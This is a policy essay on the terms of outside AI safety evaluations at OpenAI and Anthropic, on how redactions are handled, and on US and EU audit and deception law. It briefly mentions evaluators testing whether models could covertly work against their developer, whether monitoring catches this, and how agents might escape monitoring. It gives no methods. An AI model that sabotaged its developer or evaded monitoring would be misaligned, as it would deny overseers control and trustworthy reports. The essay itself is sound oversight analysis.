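Apollo has published the most about its terms. A team of six will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but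 may not do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

One unusual term restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a meeting to approve a model lasted four minutes. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI formally attested to it or if Apollo found a calendar entry showing it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of control over facts that nobody wrote down, which are often the reason for interviewing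 staff.

The other three agreements are narrower or less clear:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. The two have not yet agreed on the scope of an assessment of its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer assessment may follow in early 2027.
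- Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Zvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. There is nothing wrong with that, but readers should know about it, and about any recent acquisition talks, before they treat Goodfire as an outside check.

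Zvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI will still need a separate compliance review for that.

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the evaluators can examine. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but the objection is still a good one because it rests on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators have published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, and an employee doesn't normally need permission to choose which colleagues to talk to.

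Evaluators may find it hard to get frank answers even from the staff they do meet. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell a reviewer. A report that relies on interviews should state who chose the interviewees, whether anyone else from the company was in the room, and whether managers could find out who had said what.

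### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic gave METR much better terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details if the stakes justify it, after an internal check. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted text.

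The right to object publicly is probably the most useful of these terms, because a company will think harder before asking for a redaction if it knows the reviewer can call it unjustified. But METR has to decide whether an objection is worth the trouble, and its own account of the four-company pilot suggests that it doesn't object lightly.

Other evaluators start with less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

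- **First tier:** narrow investigations, which the evaluator can publish only with Anthropic's approval.
- **Second tier:** more information and publication without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly.
- **Third tier:** similar publication rights, plus access like an employee's.

METR is currently the only organization in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review. It reasonably wants to know first whether a newer partner can keep secrets and do the work, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to promote it. Anthropic could reduce the pressure to write a favorable review by publishing its criteria for promotion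 and excluding the content of the findings from them.

Anthropic has separate rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation and the people involved cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there, but the policy doesn't list friends or people who share an office. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

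They also have to describe the general scope of the redactions in the public version, say whether they agree with the stated reasons, and judge whether the balance between secrecy and transparency is reasonable. They must state whether any missing passage is material to their disagreements with the report. METR has done similar work. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) used four criteria to assess the redactions in a later report about the model Claude Opus 4.6.

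None of these rules applies to Anthropic's yearly procedural review. The policy's two sentences on that review don't specify who selects the reviewer, what conflicts of interest are acceptable, what access the reviewer gets or whether anyone will publish the result. Anthropic could apply most of the existing rules to the review by adding one sentence to the policy.

Here are the main terms side by side:

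| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the company controls | What the reviewer can say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Top internal models and private information | Which private facts appear, and whether to leave silently | Anything METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Code, documents and some staff | Redactions to a broad public summary | Nothing independently |
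| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with a few exclusions | Redactions in narrow categories | That it disagrees, without revealing the text |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Employee-like access, with details unsettled in October | Approval of reports, if Anthropic's rule for new evaluators applies | Not settled in October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and monitoring records | Which staff Apollo meets, what to withhold, and requests for redactions | How removals and refusals to attest limit its conclusions |
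| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The full report, apart from legally necessary redactions | Selection of the reviewer, with the trust's approval | Their scope, reasons, balance and importance |

### Why companies remove text

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Details of a model's architecture or training could save a competitor months of work, and an evaluator may work with several competitors. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

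Security is another reason to remove material. A full account of how agents could escape OpenAI's monitoring would help attackers until the company had fixed every weakness. Evaluators can be targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Companies may also have to protect people's privacy, obey export controls or keep promises to business partners.

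A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, if a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, a reviewer can't fully explain the danger without revealing something about the method. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Compliance reviews should contain less information that could help competitors than model evaluations do. A competitor learns very little about how to build a model from reading that a safety officer signed a form two days late. So readers should be more suspicious when a company wants to remove large parts of a compliance report than when it wants to remove large parts of a model evaluation.

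### Testing the remedies

Consider again the invented developer whose staff failed to handle 26 of 415 high-severity alerts as promised. Suppose the company asks the reviewer to remove four things from the public report:

- the name of the monitoring software
- an explanation of an unfixed way around it
- the total number of alerts, from which a competitor might estimate how much training the company does
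- the sentence about 17 decisions by people with no record of opening the activity log

Removing the software's name and the explanation of the flaw makes an attack harder, and most readers lose little. The sentence about the 17 decisions is merely embarrassing. It is harder to decide whether to remove the total, because it could be a real trade secret but readers need it to judge the 26 failures.

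The company and reviewer could agree before testing that the company may remove only customer data, privileged legal advice, personal details, unfixed security flaws and a short list of technical secrets. The 17 decisions would then stay in. The redaction rules for Anthropic's own Risk Reports might allow the company to remove them, because the reasons listed there are not exhaustive and include "other confidential business information", which could describe nearly everything in a company's files. Even with narrow categories, a dishonest company could remove too much if it alone decides what counts as a technical secret. The contract should name an outsider who can settle disputes within a fixed time, or at least give the reviewer the same right METR has to object in public.

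METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that METR saw but Anthropic redacted from the public version. A count like this makes it harder to remove text unnoticed. But the count would be the same whether the invented developer removed three harmless passages or three terrible ones. The reviewer should mark each removal where it occurs, with its category and approximate length.

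A count of redactions also has to start from the full report, because a company that publishes a two-page summary of a 61-page report can truthfully say that the summary has no redactions.

**A statement on whether the removals change the findings.** METR stated whether the missing information was important to its conclusions. That wording doesn't suit a findings-only report. Because such a report has no overall conclusion, the reviewer could truthfully write that no removal affected its conclusions even if the company had cut all 26 failures. A better statement would be "The company removed no exception, no number of cases tested and no commitment from the list."

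The invented reviewer couldn't sign that statement if the company removed the total. It could instead write that staff mishandled about 6% of alerts and that it left out the counts at the company's request. It would also have to leave out the number of mishandled alerts, 26, because anyone who knew that this was 6.3% of the total could work out that there were about 413 alerts. If an exception involves an unfixed flaw, the reviewer should keep the exception, name the broken commitment and say that the flaw remains unfixed, but leave out the method of attack.

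**A full copy for the board or a regulator.** Under the accord, the external auditor already reports to an independent committee of the board. The reviewer should send the committee the full text on the same day managers get it, so that managers can't edit it first. The directors could then see that someone had cut the 17 decisions. They might not object, though, because their duty is to the company and bad publicity would hurt it. The Anthropic employees who see unredacted Risk Reports could complain if the public version misled people, but they work for the company too.

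A regulator is more independent and may have the power to act. The company will worry that the text won't stay secret, since a news service obtained the tough 2021 assessment of Facebook through a public records request. A company could reasonably ask for written confidentiality terms before it hands over details of security flaws, but it has a weaker case for withholding the exceptions themselves from the regulator.

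### A disclosure page

Some evaluators already disclose much of this. SecureBio helped to write the AEF-1 standard, which includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. The public learned from SecureBio's answers about OpenAI's Astra model that the evaluator had tested for four days, one fewer than agreed, and had reduced the scope of its work. Readers who know this will rightly give the results less weight.

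A compliance reviewer could put similar answers on one page, straight after the results. For the invented developer, the page might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose us? | The independent committee of the board, from three firms. |
| Who paid? | The company paid a fixed fee of $400,000. It paid the last part when we delivered the full report, before it decided what to ask us to remove. |
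| What other business do we have with the company? | Our tax department earned $2.1 million from it last year. Nobody from that department worked on this report. We did not help to design any control we tested. |
| What did we ask for and not get? | Personnel files for staff who had raised safety concerns. |
| What arrived late? | The log of deleted alerts, 16 days after we asked for it. |
| Who chose the people we interviewed? | We did. We spoke to 11 people in private and to three with a company lawyer in the room. |
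| Who saw a draft? | Managers and the board committee, ten days before publication. Managers asked for nine changes. We made six, all corrections of fact, and list them in the appendix. |
| What did the company remove? | Two passages, about 140 words in a report of 21,000: the name of the monitoring software and an explanation of an unfixed flaw. It removed no exception, no number of cases tested and no commitment from the list. |
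| Who has the full report? | Every member of the board committee. We sent it to them directly. |

The tax work in this example is a weakness. Some readers will decide that a firm earning five times as much from tax work as from the review can't be impartial, and they may be right. The company could have avoided the problem by hiring another firm, and next year's committee will have a better reason to do so if the report includes the figure.

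## What the law says about the report and claims made from it

No law yet requires a developer to publish this kind of report or to commission the review behind it. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the auditor will have to reach a conclusion, so a list of findings won't be enough. The law on what a developer may claim about a report is already in force, and it also applies to voluntary reports, including any that companies publish under the White House accord.

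### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed it (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). The act's audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies.

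The auditor has to check whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, under which a developer must:

- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, and follow it
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
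- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

Because of the last item, the auditor has to consider the developer's public claims as well as its conduct. If the developer exaggerates the result of its 2028 audit in a press release, the 2029 auditor should report that.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules. The report must also include the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

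A findings-only report almost certainly wouldn't satisfy this. Although the Act asks for a "description" and never uses the word "opinion", nobody can describe whether a company *substantially* complied without deciding how much the exceptions matter. In agreed-upon procedures, the reviewer leaves that decision to the reader. The assessment of controls has the same problem. The auditor could attach detailed findings but would still have to state a conclusion.

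However, the Act doesn't require an opinion on safety. A developer's framework must describe its approach to thresholds, but the Act doesn't set their level. An auditor of the invented developer with the 80% pathogen threshold could find substantial compliance without judging whether 80% is too high. Illinois therefore requires a report that gives an opinion on compliance but not on safety, and many readers will probably misunderstand it.

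The Illinois General Assembly left several terms undefined, including "substantially" and "material", and didn't specify whether the audit should give reasonable or limited assurance. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for audits of financial statements, though they would normally do this kind of work under their attestation standards. The auditor also needs experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the Act describes a profession that doesn't exist. That is fair as of 2026, but an accounting firm could meet the requirement by hiring an AI evaluator as a subcontractor.

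The rule on conflicts of interest is narrow. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly break this rule, but one that earned $2.1 million a year from doing the developer's tax work might not.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a high-level summary. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It can't redact a passage just because it is embarrassing or is "confidential business information", a vague category in Anthropic's rules for its own Risk Reports. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the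 redacted version, even if they ask for access, so the Act doesn't guarantee that any regulator will see the full text. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. An auditor who reports a material deviation from the framework gives the attorney general evidence of a violation, so developers will have another reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with.

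### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so a developer that chooses to promise a yearly outside review in its framework must then have one. Anthropic could make its own promise enforceable by moving it from its voluntary policy to its SB 53 framework.

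On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither obliges a developer to hire them.

AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits the controls or processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text. From 2029, anyone who offers or conducts such an audit in California must be registered with the state. The auditor must give the client a report that covers whether the client followed its internal safety standards, anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence. The law would therefore require much of the information on the disclosure page for the invented developer, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

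Alternatively, the state will treat a licensed accountant's report as sufficient if it covers the required subjects and follows professional rules, including the AICPA's attestation standards. Those standards include agreed-upon procedures, so an accountant may be able to meet AB 1405 with a findings-only report. That is only one reading. The words "whether the client followed its standards" could call for a conclusion, and the state can still issue regulations on the point.

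Registered auditors must also show their registration number on advertisements for these audits. The state must post a notice on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but the law doesn't require advertisements to include that notice. Some customers will mistake the registration number for a sign of state approval.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which California will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January, though the state has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer could therefore show a jury a clean compliance audit after an accident, and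 the injured person's lawyer would have to explain its limits.

The EU's approach is closer to model testing. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. At least once a year, developers also check for themselves whether they are following their frameworks. A findings-only report on procedures could help with that self-assessment but wouldn't count as an outside evaluation of a model.

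### The proposed federal law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two separate checks by outsiders. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. In September one of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill has not become law, and if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear how the incoming Democratic majority will approach AI.

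The first check is a yearly compliance audit, described in nearly the same words as Illinois's. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have to report whether the company substantially complied with its framework.

The second check would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, a government-licensed verifier would assess whether the developer's framework and precautions are *adequate*. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

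That is very nearly a safety opinion, and it would fill the gap that a compliance audit leaves. The verifier of the pathogen model would have to ask whether 80% was the right threshold. But under this definition, a model that promised enormous medical benefits could pass while posing a considerable risk of disaster, and most people wouldn't call that model safe. The definition also requires a verifier to put a value on a model's future benefits, and neither accountants nor AI evaluators have an established method for doing that.

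The bill has some good rules on disclosure. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Commerce Department to examine it. And if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report that.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside check it requires | Would findings alone be enough? |
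|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 53 | In force | None, unless the developer's own framework promises one | Depends on the promise |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None | No audit duty to meet |
| California AB 1405 | Signed; registration from 2029 | None; it regulates audits that happen | Possibly, if an accountant does the work |
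| California SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by 2028 | None | No audit duty to meet |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to the AI Act | Evaluation of models, with exceptions | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Compliance audit, plus a check on adequacy for the largest developers | No |

### When the headline misleads and the fine print is true

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices across the United States. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression, or "net impression", so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

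Fine print often fails to cure a false headline because reasonable people may read only the headline. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2006, a company had mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, that looked like refunds. Small print on the back explained that anyone who cashed one was agreeing to pay for internet service. About 225,000 people and businesses were billed, and fewer than 1 in 100 ever logged on. The court found the mailing deceptive even though the small print was accurate.

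An older case is even closer to AI safety reviews. Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and said its tyres had to pass the company's inspections. The FTC found that this implied the tyres were free of defects, which no inspection could guarantee. In 1973 an appeals court upheld the FTC's order, noting that a finding of deception would be hard to overturn if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers.

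Those figures make the proposed reader experiment legally relevant as well as considerate to readers. In the invented results, 20% of people who read the *strong* version of the summary still thought the reviewer had found the models safe. Some people answer any survey carelessly, so a legal test would need to separate the effect of the wording from careless answers. To do this, researchers would ask the same safety question of a control group who had read something harmless, and subtract that group's rate. If 12% of the control group also said yes, the wording would account for only 8 percentage points.

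The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A security specialist at a bank may know that a SOC 2 report doesn't cover a model's behaviour, but a parent choosing a chatbot probably won't know that. A developer could therefore use technical language in a document for the specialist, even if the same language would mislead parents on a public page.

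The FTC is already investigating AI companies' safety practices. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which concern possible consumer protection violations and reportedly ask for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation. It isn't clear whether the inquiry covers claims about outside reviews, but documents on safeguards could easily include a reviewer's drafts or emails between marketing staff about how to describe a report.

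### The ban on misleading safety claims

Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 bars frontier AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Illinois copied both bans.

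SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would usually fall outside SB 53, though the FTC could still act on it.

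An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer relies on a reviewer's report to announce that it always followed its 24-hour alert rule, and it later emerges that an engineer had secretly deleted alerts. The developer would have a strong defence, unless the report had disclosed the deletions and the communications team hadn't read that far. The defence would then be weak because, although the team might honestly have believed the announcement, it isn't reasonable to summarise a report without reading all of it.

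The FRONTIER Act could weaken this protection. Its section on transparency bans only false statements that a developer makes knowingly in the reports it must publish with new models. It wouldn't cover a press release about an audit. Saxena reports that the office of Lori Trahan, another of the bill's sponsors, expects the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized". If that removes the state bans, protection against false claims would depend mostly on the FTC's general rule.

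### Once a developer sells shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Once a developer has done this, a misleading statement about a safety review can harm investors as well as customers, and investors can sue.

An American company that offers shares to the public files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company can be liable even if it made an honest mistake.

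The 1933 Act also gives the reviewer some power. Under the SEC's Rule 436, a company that quotes or summarises an expert's report in a registration statement must file the expert's written consent. The invented developer would therefore need its accountants' consent to write in its prospectus, "Our accountants found that staff followed 26 of the 30 safety commitments they checked." The rule defines an expert as an accountant, an engineer or anyone else whose profession gives authority to their statements, which would probably include an AI evaluator.

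A reviewer who consents becomes liable under Section 11 for the part of the document based on its authority. It can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that part was true. Accountants are exempt for limited reviews of a company's quarterly accounts, but the exemption doesn't cover a limited review of AI controls.

Many reviewers of safety procedures will therefore refuse. The developer can then leave the report out or present the results as its own view, such as "We believe that we followed 26 of 30 commitments." SEC staff guidance lets a company mention that it considered an outsider's work if the company takes responsibility for the conclusion. Either way, the reviewer can stop a bad summary before the developer publishes it.

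A claim phrased as a belief can still mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that writes "we believe our safety controls are effective" and mentions an outside review has a similar problem if the reviewer only compared dates on forms.

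Outside the registration statement, the main rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers misleading statements connected with buying or selling shares. These can include a blog post, a system card or a tweet from the chief executive. The rule also applies to private companies' shares, but a listed company has many more investors who might sue. Investors have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, which makes these claims harder to prove than claims under Section 11. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague boasts such as "we take safety seriously", because no sensible investor relies on them. A factual claim such as "an outside firm audited our models" is much riskier for the company.

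### "Independently audited for safety"

Suppose a developer writes "independently audited for safety" on its newest model's page and links to a findings-only report. The report's first page states clearly that nobody tested any model.

| Words | What many readers would understand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Independently" | The reviewer had no ties to the company | Under the international standard, the reviewer may not have had to be independent |
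| "audited" | An expert investigated and reached an overall conclusion | The reviewer carried out listed steps and reached none |
| "for safety" | Somebody judged the model safe | The reviewer checked whether staff followed certain rules |

The FTC would have a strong case. The impression is false, and the agency presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to consumers. The link wouldn't help the developer much, since most visitors won't follow it and the report contradicts the headline instead of qualifying it. Under the FTC's policy, a seller is responsible for a false meaning that reasonable people could take from its claim, even if they could also take it in a way that is true. That rule would apply if the developer argued that it meant "audited for compliance with our safety framework".

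SB 53 probably applies too, if the law covers the model. A reader would take the sentence as a claim about how the developer manages its most serious risks, and perhaps about whether it complies with its framework. The good-faith exception seems very unlikely to apply, because the developer had the first page of the report. In a prospectus, the same words could lead to claims under Section 11 and might require the reviewer's consent, which it would be unwise for the reviewer to give.

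None of this is certain, because courts have decided few cases about AI safety claims and a judge might consider the whole page, including a prominent sentence beside the claim. It would be much safer to write, "An outside firm checked whether staff followed 30 of our safety rules. It found exceptions to four and did not test our models."

### What the reviewer risks

A reviewer can be liable to its client for careless work, though the engagement letter often caps that liability. Its liability to everyone else depends on state law and the kind of harm.

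American courts have often protected accountants from being sued over financial losses by people who were not their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on carelessly audited accounts of a rubber importer that later collapsed. New York's highest court did not let the lender sue the accountants for negligence, because it feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It did allow a claim for fraud, which could include certifying something as true with no real basis for believing it. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court took a middle position, letting people whom the auditor intended to influence sue over a negligent misstatement. A reviewer who names the public as intended users may therefore enlarge the group that can sue, which is a reason to restrict the report's use instead.

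Courts give reviewers less protection when someone is injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. A California appeals court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that the publisher had taken reasonable care to examine the product. A reviewer who gives an AI developer a seal could face a similar claim, but one who reports that three of four forms had the right date is promising much less.

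Regulators can also act against a reviewer. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had advertised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. AB 1405 will let California remove auditors from its register.

Some people worry that these risks will produce reports that are accurate but nearly useless to the public. A reviewer might earn $400,000 from a job, while the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under the state laws is $1 billion, 2,500 times the fee. A court could later find any judgement in the report careless. The sensible response for the firm is therefore to check only dates and signatures, fill the first page with disclaimers, and avoid looking at anything alarming.

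The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, even if they were badly negligent. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, relies on a different penalty, in which the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate. This is a much weaker threat to a large accounting firm for which AI is a sideline than to a firm with no other business. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for many years before anyone noticed its poor work.

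The revocation rule could also create a new kind of uninformative report. A verifier keeps its licence after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The safest strategy for a verifier is therefore to list every weakness it can think of and recommend fixing them all, but a developer given hundreds of recommendations can't easily tell which few matter.

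A cap on liability would probably work better than full immunity. A reviewer could be liable for careless findings up to, say, ten times its fee, with no cap for fraud. With a $4 million cap, the invented reviewer would have good reason to check the alert logs properly but could still buy insurance. That amount would be far too little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so the developer would have to remain fully liable.

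The bill's immunity is also misdirected, because it protects licensed verifiers, who would judge whether precautions are adequate, but not firms that only audit compliance. Illinois gives its auditors no immunity either. An auditor who gives no opinion on safety could therefore have less legal protection than a verifier who wrongly approves a developer's precautions.
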